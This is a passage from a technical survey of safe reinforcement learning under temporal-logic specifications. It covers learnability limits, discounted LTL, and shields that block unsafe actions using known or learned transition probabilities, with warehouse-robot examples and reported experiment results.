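For $\delta=0.05$, that is about 2,300 samples if $p=0.001$ and 2.3 million if $p=10^{-6}$. Since $p$ is unknown, no number chosen in advance is enough. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy also rose steeply when $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Alur and colleagues (2021) independently proved the impossibility for safety formulas.

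These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible environment, but they don't mean that learning usually fails. PAC algorithms exist if an engineer can vouch that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, such as 1 in 10,000. But this is one more assumption about the environment, and a new event with a probability below $p_{\min}$ would break it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know $p_{\min}$. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}=1/2^k$ and also sets the permitted error and failure probability to $1/2^k$. Eventually the assumed value falls below the true one, and every later stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, only an optimal policy meets the guarantee. Because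 the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm eventually outputs only optimal policies. This result covers formulas of the form "eventually reach the goal", to which the rest of LTL can be reduced.

However, nobody can tell when that point has come, because it depends on $p_{\min}$ and on the gap, for which the paper gives only a worst-case lower bound. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, this bound is about $10^{-58}$. The algorithm does far better in practice, and across nine benchmarks the policy typically settled by stage 2. But in the one the paper describes in detail, the upper and lower bounds on the policy's value only began to converge around stage 16. Anyone who needs those bounds for verification would have to wait much longer than someone who only wants a good policy. The guarantee also assumes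 that the MDP stays the same, so if warehouse traffic changes every month, the learner may never reach the stage where the guarantee applies.

### Discounting the logic itself

Another approach changes what the formula means. De Alfaro and colleagues introduced discounting into temporal logic in 2003, and *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) applies a later version to learning. Each temporal operator gets a discount factor $\lambda<1$, and a run receives a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. The formula $F_\lambda\,p$ has value $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$. The formula $G_\lambda\,p$ has value $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if $p$ never fails.

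One can think of $\lambda$ as a chance of stopping. Suppose the process stops with probability 0.01 after each step ($\lambda=0.99$) and the robot fails with probability 0.001 per step. The probability of no failure before stopping is

$$\frac{0.999\times0.01}{1-0.999\times0.99}\approx0.91$$

The formula's value is about 0.99 with a failure rate of 0.0001 and 1 with a rate of zero. A small change in the environment now causes a small change in the value, and Alur and colleagues (2023) show that PAC learning becomes possible. If all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards can represent the formula's value exactly. If they use several discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

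The drawback of discounting is that late violations lower the score less than early ones. With $\lambda=0.99$, a policy that is certain to collide at step 500 scores 0.993 on $G_\lambda\,\neg\text{collision}$. A policy with a 1% chance of colliding immediately and no risk afterwards scores 0.990, so maximizing the score selects the policy that is certain to collide.

The full delivery formula joins delivery and safety with "and", so a run's score is the smaller of the two values. A delivery at step 20 is worth 0.82 and a collision at step 200 still leaves 0.87 for safety, so the run scores 0.82, the same as it would without the collision. Once the robot has delivered at step 20, no collision after about step 170 lowers the score. Setting $\lambda$ closer to 1 moves this point later but makes rare risks matter more, so the agent needs more data. For a robot that works in shifts, a limit on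 collisions per shift is probably a better specification. It is also learnable, and it treats a collision in the last minute the same as one in the first.

### Deep reinforcement learning for LTL

The product construction also works with neural networks, but the rewards are sparse. The warehouse robot receives no reward until it happens to make its first delivery. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) uses the automaton to estimate which stages of the task are closer to success and steers exploration towards them. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) instead makes the rewards differentiable, so the agent can use the simulator to work out how to improve an action. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that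 planning over a range of plausible environment models takes fewer samples than model-free learning.

DeepLTL trains one network for many formulas. It searches the formula's automaton for paths to an accepting cycle and turns each path into a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. The agent trains on random sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Given a new formula, DeepLTL lists the possible sequences and follows the one the network rates highest, without retraining. After 15 million training steps, it completed between 86% and 100% of episodes on each of 16 complex finite tasks. Of the two older methods compared, one completed between 7% and 100%, and the other between 0% and 100%.

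Jackermeier and Abate discount every step to encourage efficient behaviour, accepting that the result may not maximise the probability of satisfying the specification. They test infinite tasks by counting completed cycles per episode, which is useful evidence but can't show that the cycles continue forever. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tests agents on longer formulas with more things to avoid, where progress and safety conflict more often.

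All of these methods assume fixed transition probabilities, whereas reactive synthesis assumes an adversary. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) extends the reward schemes to games in which an adversary controls some of the states, and learns controllers that maximise the worst-case probability of satisfying the specification. The guarantee still holds when the environment changes, as long as the adversary in the game could have produced the new behaviour. Bozkurt also ranks the objectives, with safety first, the rest of the LTL specification second and the quality of control third, so more deliveries can never make up for a higher risk of collision.

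Even then, the ranking applies only to the policy at the end of training. The agent learns that collisions are bad partly by colliding, and preventing collisions during training requires a shield.

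## Computing the allowed actions when the environment model is known

Before training starts, an algorithm can compute from a finite environment model which actions a shield should allow. For a safety specification, it solves a game like the one in reactive synthesis, except that the agent moves first and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows, however unlikely.

### Solving a safety game

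Let $F$ be the set of states that don't violate the specification, and let $T(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm computes

$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{\,s\in W_i:\ T(s,a)\subseteq W_i\text{ for some action }a\,\}$$

Each round deletes the states where, for every action, the environment can move outside the current set. The algorithm stops at the fixed point, when a round deletes nothing. The remaining set $W$ is the winning region, and the allowed actions in a state $s \in W$ are the actions $a$ with $T(s,a)\subseteq W$. This computation takes time linear in the size of the graph (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

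Suppose a warehouse has a slippery ramp with a busy forklift lane at its foot. The model has six states, including "collision", which is the only unsafe one:

| State | Action | Possible next states | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | dock | yes |
| Dock | leave | aisle | yes |
| Aisle | return | dock | yes |
| Aisle | go on | aisle, crossing | yes |
| Crossing | turn back | aisle | yes |
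| Crossing | take the ramp | dock, ramp | no |
| Ramp | brake | ramp, foot of ramp | no |
| Ramp | drive | foot of ramp | no |
| Foot of ramp | turn left | dock, collision | no |
| Foot of ramp | turn right | aisle, collision | no |

The algorithm starts with the five states other than "collision". In round 1, it deletes the foot of the ramp, because both turns there can end in a collision. In round 2, it deletes the ramp, because both actions there can lead to the foot. It deletes nothing in round 3, so the winning region consists of the dock, the aisle and the crossing. Within this region, the shield blocks only one action, taking the ramp. It blocks this action even though the robot would still be two moves away from any collision, and would do so even if only one in a million trips on the ramp ended in a collision.

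*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw 0 to 1, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The algorithm automatically computes a shield that forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would take the tank from 94 litres to 100.

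### Learning inside the limits

Once the shield has removed the forbidden actions, every remaining run meets the safety specification, and the agent can look for the most rewarding one. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses this two-step approach. It first computes a permissive strategy, which gives a set of allowed actions instead of a single one. This strategy must guarantee the specification and include every memoryless winning strategy. For safety specifications, there is always a maximally permissive strategy, which includes all winning strategies, so an agent that stays within it can still find the best correct policy.

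The agent then learns an unknown reward by maximin Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that assumes the environment always makes the move that is worst for the agent. In one experiment, a robot had to avoid colliding with another robot on a grid and earned 1 point for each move that ended diagonal to the other robot. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that needs $k$ moves before its first reward can earn at most $0.9^k/(1-0.9)$, which is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for $k$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. On a 4 × 4 grid, the learned strategy reached exactly these values, so it was optimal.

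Alshiekh and colleagues object that this method doesn't work with neural networks. Their own shield works with any learning algorithm and needs only a coarse model of whatever matters for safety. They tested it in several environments:

- **Grid with walls and bombs.** An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe moves never reached the maximum reward, but the shielded agent did.
- **Self-driving car.** A shielded DQN agent never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.
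- **Seaquest, an Atari submarine game.** The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score.

Computing the shield took at most two seconds in the grid and car experiments.

### Filtering before the choice or overriding it afterwards

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, as some versions of DQN and PPO do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a trained policy.

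Post-shielding makes it hard to decide what the agent should learn from an override. Suppose the robot chooses the ramp and the shield makes it turn back. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the resulting reward to turning back, since that is what the robot did. Alshiekh and colleagues also update the rejected action, either with a punishment or with the same reward. In both cases the final policy may still choose the ramp, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one grid experiment, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the optimal path.

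Learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument applies only while the shield stays fixed. If the loop recomputes the shield after a change in the environment, the agent faces a different MDP and convergence has to start over.

### Why liveness is harder than safety

For safety, it is enough that every action keeps the agent in the winning region. For liveness, each action can keep the goal within reach while the agent never gets there. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a game of two states. In warehouse terms, a robot has to make a delivery eventually, but it earns 10 points for every step at the dock, including the step when it leaves, and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that waits $n$ times before leaving earns

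$$100\,(1-0.9^{\,n+1})$$

That is about 69 points for 10 waits and 99.5 for 50. A robot that eventually leaves could always have scored a higher total by waiting once more, but waiting forever violates the specification. Wen and colleagues conclude that an optimal strategy needs infinite memory. Strictly speaking, no optimal strategy therefore exists.

A fixed list of allowed actions can't let the robot wait without also letting it wait forever. One workaround is a counter that forces the robot to leave within $k$ steps, which turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Wen and colleagues tested this on a 3 × 3 grid where the robot had to keep returning to either of two corners. A permissive strategy without a counter earned at most 5.7 points out of 10. The maximum rose to 8.1 with a counter limit of 4 and to 9.9 with a limit of 20, while learning time grew from 10 seconds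 to 276.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that blocks only actions that would put the goal out of reach, such as draining the battery. They assume that the agent keeps choosing random actions with some small probability. If the robot at the dock acts at random 5% of the time and has two actions, it takes at most 40 steps on average to leave. But engineers often switch off exploration after training, and the robot is then no longer guaranteed to leave.

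### Limiting risk instead of excluding it

In some environments no action is completely safe. If a sensor failure at any step could cause a collision, the safety game deletes every state and there is no winning region. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate the risk of each action in an MDP:

$$\rho(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

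Here $V_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ that any policy can achieve. Their shield allows action $a$ if $\delta\,\rho(s,a)$ is at most the risk of the safest action. At $\delta=0.5$, for example, the agent may choose any action with up to twice the minimum risk. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) instead use a fixed threshold and allow every action with $\rho(s,a)\le\varepsilon$.

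Over an infinite run, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so Jansen and colleagues calculate risk over the next 10 steps. They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man during 300 training episodes. With one ghost on a small board, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts on a larger board, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent never won, with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that a 10-step horizon is too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also have contributed, because the safest way to escape one ghost can lead straight to another.

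### How small risks add up

An example from Könighofer and colleagues shows that limiting the risk of each action does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. A robot has to pass four crossings. At each one, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of collision or a detour with no risk, and the specification limits the total risk to 10%.

At the first crossing, a shortcut followed by three detours carries a 10% risk of collision, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the robot gets through, the same calculation gives 10% at the second crossing, and the shield allows another shortcut. A robot that takes all four shortcuts collides with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%. The calculation of $\rho$ assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield doesn't enforce this. A stricter threshold of 5% would block every shortcut, even though the specification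 permits one.

Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider methods that restrict the robot for risks it took earlier, even if nothing went wrong, conservative and hard to compute. Their shield guarantees that the robot always has a way to keep its *remaining* risk within the limit. But it doesn't limit the share of deliveries that end in a collision, which matters more to a company that runs thousands of them.

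The difference can be large in practice. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that blocks actions whose risk exceeds the minimum by more than a fixed amount. In a power-management problem with a 1% limit on total risk, the shield blocked almost nothing, and a reward-seeking agent reached an unsafe state with probability 48%.

### Shields that limit the total risk

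Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can't both limit total risk and leave every sufficiently safe policy unchanged. Their proof uses an example similar to the following. A dispatcher sends a robot to the left or right aisle with equal probability. In each aisle the robot can drive carefully, with no risk, or recklessly, which always causes a collision. The limit on total risk is 50%.

A robot that is reckless in only one aisle, whether left or right, meets the limit. But the shield observes only one aisle in each run. A shield that allows reckless driving in both aisles lets an always-reckless robot collide every time, while one that forbids it in either aisle interferes with a policy that meets the limit. The same problem can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1.

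Their solution builds the shield gradually, starting with only the safest actions. After each episode, the algorithm considers the choices the agent proposed and adds one only if the riskiest policy the larger shield would allow still meets the limit. In the example, the shield allows whichever reckless choice the agent proposes first and excludes the other. Over time the shield approaches a "saturated" one, which can't allow any further policy without exceeding the limit.

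The shield must not change during an episode. Otherwise it could allow reckless driving on whichever side the robot was sent, and every run would end in a collision. A loop that uses the current run to update its shield should therefore wait until the episode ends before applying the update.

In the power-management problem, this method kept the total risk at 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, only slightly more than the 77% allowed by a shield that permitted no avoidable risk. The gain was larger in a drone-delivery problem with a 20% risk limit, where the gradual method allowed 54% of choices and the zero-risk shield allowed 21%. The gradual method's total risk there was 16%. The fixed-margin shield allowed almost all choices, but its 24% risk exceeded the limit.

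Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an explicit risk budget. Each state $s$ comes with a remaining budget $q$, and the agent chooses both an action $a$ and a budget $q(s')$ for each possible next state. These choices must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s')\ge V_{\min}(s')$$

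An unsafe state has $V_{\min}=1$. At the first of the four crossings, the robot has a budget of $q=0.1$. Taking the shortcut requires $0.1\times1+0.9\,q'\le0.1$, so the new budget $q'$ must be 0 and the robot has to take detours from then on. If it takes a detour, it keeps its budget for later. In the two-aisle example, the robot has to divide its budget between the aisles before it knows where the dispatcher will send it. It can assign the whole budget to one aisle, but that leaves none for the other.

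Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy based only on the current state and remaining budget keeps the total risk within the limit, both during and after training. In practice they replace $V_{\min}$ with a slightly higher value, because the usual algorithm approaches $V_{\min}$ from below and stopping it early would understate the risk. They tested the method with PPO in six environments, using risk limits from 0.1% to 5%, and the agent stayed within the limit throughout training. Two standard methods that learn to respect a limit also appeared to stay within it, but neither earned a good reward in every environment.

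This looks like the best option when the agent trains from scratch, because the agent can learn how to use its budget. The gradual method of Heck and colleagues suits an existing policy that nobody wants to retrain.

### What current tools can handle

Until recently, using a probabilistic shield required substantial custom programming. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to common reinforcement learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action once, before training, and then works as a pre-shield or post-shield. It also handles games that combine chance with an adversary. A companion library generates the model automatically for a set of grid worlds.

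In one demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold". This guarantee holds for each action, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but risks above zero can still add up, as they do at the four crossings.

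TempestPy stores every state individually, which its authors say restricts it to small state spaces. They don't report model sizes or computation times, but other experiments give an idea of the scale:

| Experiment | Size of model | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank (Alshiekh and colleagues) | 602 states | under 1 second |
| Two robots on a 10 × 10 grid (Wen and colleagues) | 19,440 states | 5 minutes |
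| Drone delivery (Heck and colleagues) | 87,000 states | under 1 second, for $V_{\min}$ only |
| Pac-Man with four ghosts (Jansen and colleagues) | about 270,000 separate checks, many on models of roughly a million states | 5.5 hours on one processor core |

The number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects. A robot and three forklifts that can each be in 100 places have 100 million joint positions. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) say the best methods can handle billions of states, but this depends on leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. On one Pac-Man board, ignoring which dots Pac-Man has eaten reduces the model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. Jansen and colleagues then analyse only the part within 10 steps of each decision.

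### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the model correctly describes everything that affects safety. As with the minepump, a change in frequencies alone doesn't invalidate the result of a safety game, but a single missing outcome can. Suppose new traffic rules mean that a robot going on from the aisle can end up on the ramp. The old shield still allows "go on", and once the robot is on the ramp, no action can rule out a collision. If an engineer adds the new outcome and runs the algorithm again, the winning region stays the same, but the shield now blocks "go on". This makes the robot safe again but prevents it from reaching the crossing.

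The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, like a GR(1) controller whose assumptions have failed, offers no protection once the environment behaves in a way its model excludes. Their construction counts such behaviour as a win for the agent, so the shield allows every action from then on unless engineers add a fallback or a monitor that triggers a new synthesis.

A probabilistic shield also needs accurate probabilities. If the shortcut's true risk is 20% instead of the assumed 10%, the shield still lets the robot take one shortcut, and the total risk is twice the limit. When the probabilities are estimated from data, the shield has to account for the error in the estimates.

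## Estimating unknown transition probabilities and asking for more data

A warehouse operator often knows that a robot braking on a wet floor might stop or slide into the crossing, but not how likely each outcome is. The operator has the transition graph of the MDP but not its probabilities. The robot can estimate these by counting outcomes, but an estimate from a few dozen attempts may be far off, and a shield computed as if it were exact may allow actions that exceed the risk limit.

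### From counts to intervals

Suppose the robot has braked $n$ times in some state and slid $k$ times, so the estimated probability of sliding is $k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits the error of this estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value is within

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate. For $\delta=0.0001$, getting $\eta$ down to 5 percentage points takes 1,981 visits, and halving it again takes four times as many. The square root is what makes precision so expensive. Someone who left it out by mistake would think that 100 visits were enough.

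An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of a single value. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute these bounds. The resulting intervals are called PAC intervals, after the probably approximately correct learning discussed earlier. All the intervals have to contain their true values at the same time, so the paper divides the permitted error probability among the intervals. With 1,000 uncertain transitions and $\delta=0.0001$ for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most 10%.

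*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) uses the same inequality, but its formula divides the half-width, rather than the error probability, by the number of transitions. This is presumably a mistake, since it would make the intervals narrower as the model grows.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary when events are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, gives an upper bound of 5% on the probability of a slide after only 194 visits without one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of interval.

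Suilen and colleagues also propose a faster method without a statistical guarantee, linearly updated intervals. It starts with a very wide interval $[l,u]$, such as 0.01% to 99.99%, and treats this as if it came from a small number $m$ of earlier observations. After $N$ visits with $k$ slides, the new bounds are

$$l'=\frac{m\,l+k}{m+N},\qquad u'=\frac{m\,u+k}{m+N}$$

The method keeps two values of $m$, initially 5 and 10. It uses the larger one if the new data fit the current intervals and the smaller one if they conflict, so that conflicting data count for more. Both values then increase by $N$. After 100 visits with one slide, the interval runs from 0.9% to 10%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality at $\delta=0.0001$ gives 0% to 23%.

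### Robust and optimistic shields

An interval MDP gives a range for the risk of each action. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes, each with its own risk of a later collision:

| Outcome | Probability interval | Risk of collision from there | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 60–85% | 0% | 60% | 85% |
| Busy aisle | 10–30% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Collision | 5–20% | 100% | 20% | 5% |
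| **Total risk** | | | **30%** | **10%** |

To find the worst case, the algorithm first sets each outcome's probability to its lower bound. The lower bounds add up to 75%, and the algorithm assigns the remaining 25% to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. To find the best case, it assigns the remaining 25% to the safest outcomes first.

If the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the worst case and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the best case and allows it. Over several steps, a robust shield computes

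$$V(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the intervals, and $V$ is 1 in unsafe states. An optimistic shield replaces the maximum with a minimum.

Galesloot and colleagues compute a robust shield from a fixed dataset. They prove that every action it allows meets the risk threshold in the real environment, at the confidence level of the intervals. Small risks can still add up, as with the per-action shields for known models. The guarantee requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold in the worst case. If a state has no such action, the shield allows all actions whose risk is within a margin $\kappa$ of the safest one, and the guarantee no longer applies. This exception matters most when data are scarce and almost every action looks dangerous.

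The shield was tested with algorithms that improve an existing policy from recorded data. In a Pac-Man game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of 1,000 runs with the shield did better than the average run without it.

### Learning the model and the shield together

A robot that learns while operating keeps producing new data, so its shield can improve as it learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield repeatedly during training. The agent learns by Q-learning and records every transition. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the model from all the data so far, and a model checker computes a new shield. By default, the shield is robust, uses linearly updated intervals and allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies,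 it allows those whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the safest action's.

Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 configurations 100 times each in five simulated environments. With the default settings, the final policies performed as follows:

| Environment | States | Main danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
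| Antlion | 400 | slipping towards a stationary predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | slipping into holes on the way to several goals | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | a profitable road with a delayed risk | 5.12 | 0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | checkpoints close to a gravity well | 8.27 | about 4% |

They compared these results with an unshielded agent, which received a penalty for safety violations, and an "oracle" agent, whose shield used the true probabilities. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The oracle agent earned 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. The agent with the adaptive shield was therefore about as safe as the oracle agent but earned less than half as much.

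In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. The unshielded agent took the profitable road and earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. Adaptive shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer gave the same result. With a lookahead of 100 steps, unsafe episodes fell to 0% and the reward to 5.12. An oracle shield with this lookahead must also block the profitable road, since the road's true risk is eight times the limit.

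Brorholt and colleagues say that every step on this road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. But a constant risk that adds up to 40% over 100 steps would already reach about 32% after 75, so a 75-step lookahead should have been enough. The unsafe states must therefore come near the end of the road. In any case, more data can't correct a lookahead too short to include them.

A longer lookahead can make a policy safer but reduce its reward. In the gravity environment, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% but cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

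They also tried PAC intervals, optimistic shields and a point estimate for each transition. The robust PAC shield sometimes didn't get enough data to make precise estimates. The point estimate starts with all outcomes equally likely and changes slowly, so after one slide in 100 visits to a state with two outcomes, the estimated slide risk is still 8.5%. This may explain why the agent using it in the antlion environment hardly left its starting area.

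Robust shields didn't always lead to safer policies, and in the aircraft environment the optimistic shields did better. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and keeps using it, which narrows that route's intervals. Other routes still have wide intervals and look more dangerous, so the robust shield keeps the agent on the first one even if a safer route exists. The shield in this environment also relied mostly on its fallback rule, which helps explain why the final risk was 8.3%, above the 5% threshold.

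More frequent updates could also worsen results. Updating the antlion shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and roughly doubled the share of unsafe episodes. A likely reason is that each new shield changes which actions are available before the agent has adapted to the last one. In the sinkholes environment, however, updating every 250 or 500 episodes gave higher rewards than the default.

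### What it costs to clear a blocked action

A robust shield treats an untried action the same way as one known to be dangerous, because both have a high worst-case risk. If the shield blocks an untried action, the agent collects no data about it, so its interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it, no matter how many more episodes the agent runs.

Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent occasionally ignore the shield. At each step, it has a 5% chance of picking a random action, which can be one the shield blocks. When they restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agents in the antlion and gravity environments failed to find routes with higher rewards. In some other environments the restriction made little difference, because the first route the agent found was good enough.

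Randomly trying blocked actions can substantially reduce safety. Suppose a crossing has four actions, and the shield, which has a collision risk limit of 5%, blocks one whose true risk is 1%. Random exploration tries this action on 1.25% of visits. Using Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta=0.0001$, the upper bound on the risk falls to 5% only after about 3,100 attempts, which takes nearly 250,000 visits to the crossing and causes about 31 collisions. Clopper-Pearson intervals would reduce this to roughly 400 attempts and 4 collisions. If the true risk is 10%, the action should be blocked, but the agent still tries it at random and has about 1.25 collisions per 1,000 visits.

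An optimistic shield doesn't avoid this problem, because it allows an action until the data show that it is dangerous. If an action has a 10% risk and the limit is 5%, showing this with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 2,000 attempts, which would cause about 200 collisions. If collisions are expensive, it is better to collect these data in a simulator, or at low speed if the outcomes would be the same.

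To reduce the number of attempts, the loop should collect data on the transitions that could settle the verifier's verdict. For example, the verdict is undecided if the risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. Suilen and colleagues compute the policy that would best satisfy the specification if every uncertain probability took its most favourable value. They follow this policy to collect data and restart whenever further steps can't change the outcome. Whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, they update the probability intervals, this optimistic policy and a robust policy. The user can stop at any point and take the best robust policy so far, with a worst-case estimate of its performance.

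In Suilen and colleagues' tests on six small problems, linearly updated intervals were always the first to produce an optimal policy. In one problem with a chain of 30 states, all the interval methods chose wrong actions for a time. The linearly updated and PAC intervals recovered after about 100 runs, while an older reinforcement learning algorithm, UCRL2, needed about 100,000. However, they assume that the agent can sample freely, and they don't count accidents during data collection.

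An agent can also learn when to look for information. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports training agents to look for information when success depends on it. In one task, a robot must find the position of a bridge.

### Limiting total risk with learned probabilities

The shields so far limit the risk of each action separately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) instead limit the total risk by extending the risk budget described earlier to learned intervals. The budgets $q(s')$ for the possible next states must now stay within the current budget $q$ even in the worst case:

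$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,q(s')\le q$$

Suppose the robot has a total risk budget of 15% and considers a shortcut with a true collision risk of 10%. If the shield has the exact probability, the robot keeps a budget of about 5.6% after getting through safely. If the learned interval is 7% to 13%, the shield must use 13%, which leaves only 2.3%. More samples would narrow the interval and recover some of the lost budget.

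Their main theorem is that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield keeps the total risk in the real environment within the limit, both during and after training. The intervals hold only with a stated confidence, such as 95%, so the guarantee does too.

The shield can track an abstraction of the environment's state, which merges states that differ only in irrelevant details. For the theorem to apply, merged states must have the same labels, the same available actions and, for each action, the same probabilities of leading to each abstract state. For example, an abstraction could leave out the colour of a robot's cargo, but not its weight if heavy loads made the robot slide further. Sampling more data wouldn't make up for leaving out the weight, because the average over light and heavy loads may be precise but wrong for both.

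They also prove that the shield allows nearly optimal safe policies once the intervals are narrow enough. This requires the stronger condition that the history of abstract states and actions determines the exact history of the environment. A shield that leaves out the cargo's colour can therefore be safe but exclude the best safe policy. The error bound also includes the expected time until a run is either unsafe or permanently safe. Their general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states, so for most models the result only describes what happens in the limit.

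In the experiments, a simulator provided between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Otherwise, the robust shields met the required safety level, while a shield using point estimates often violated it. With more samples, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield using the true probabilities. The tests used only three random seeds and 15 evaluation episodes, so the evidence for the safety level comes mainly from the theorem.

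### When the transition graph is unknown

If the graph is also unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) rely on the earlier assumption that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If $p_{\min}$ is 1%, a Clopper-Pearson interval with error probability $\tau=0.0001$ rules out any other outcome once an action has led to the same state 986 times in a row. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.1%, this takes about 9,900 repetitions.

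Sometimes the designers don't even have a list of states. Automata learning builds one from recorded runs. It starts with a tree with a separate branch for every observed history, then merges points in the tree if what follows them looks the same. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) uses this method to update a shield during training. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in a given situation if the action led to trouble in a similar one. With too little evidence, merging may confuse different situations, so the method merges two points only if the runs contain the same sequence of events after both and that sequence is longer than a set minimum. The shield treats untried actions as safe, so the agent can keep exploring, but the shield can't prevent the first accident of each kind.

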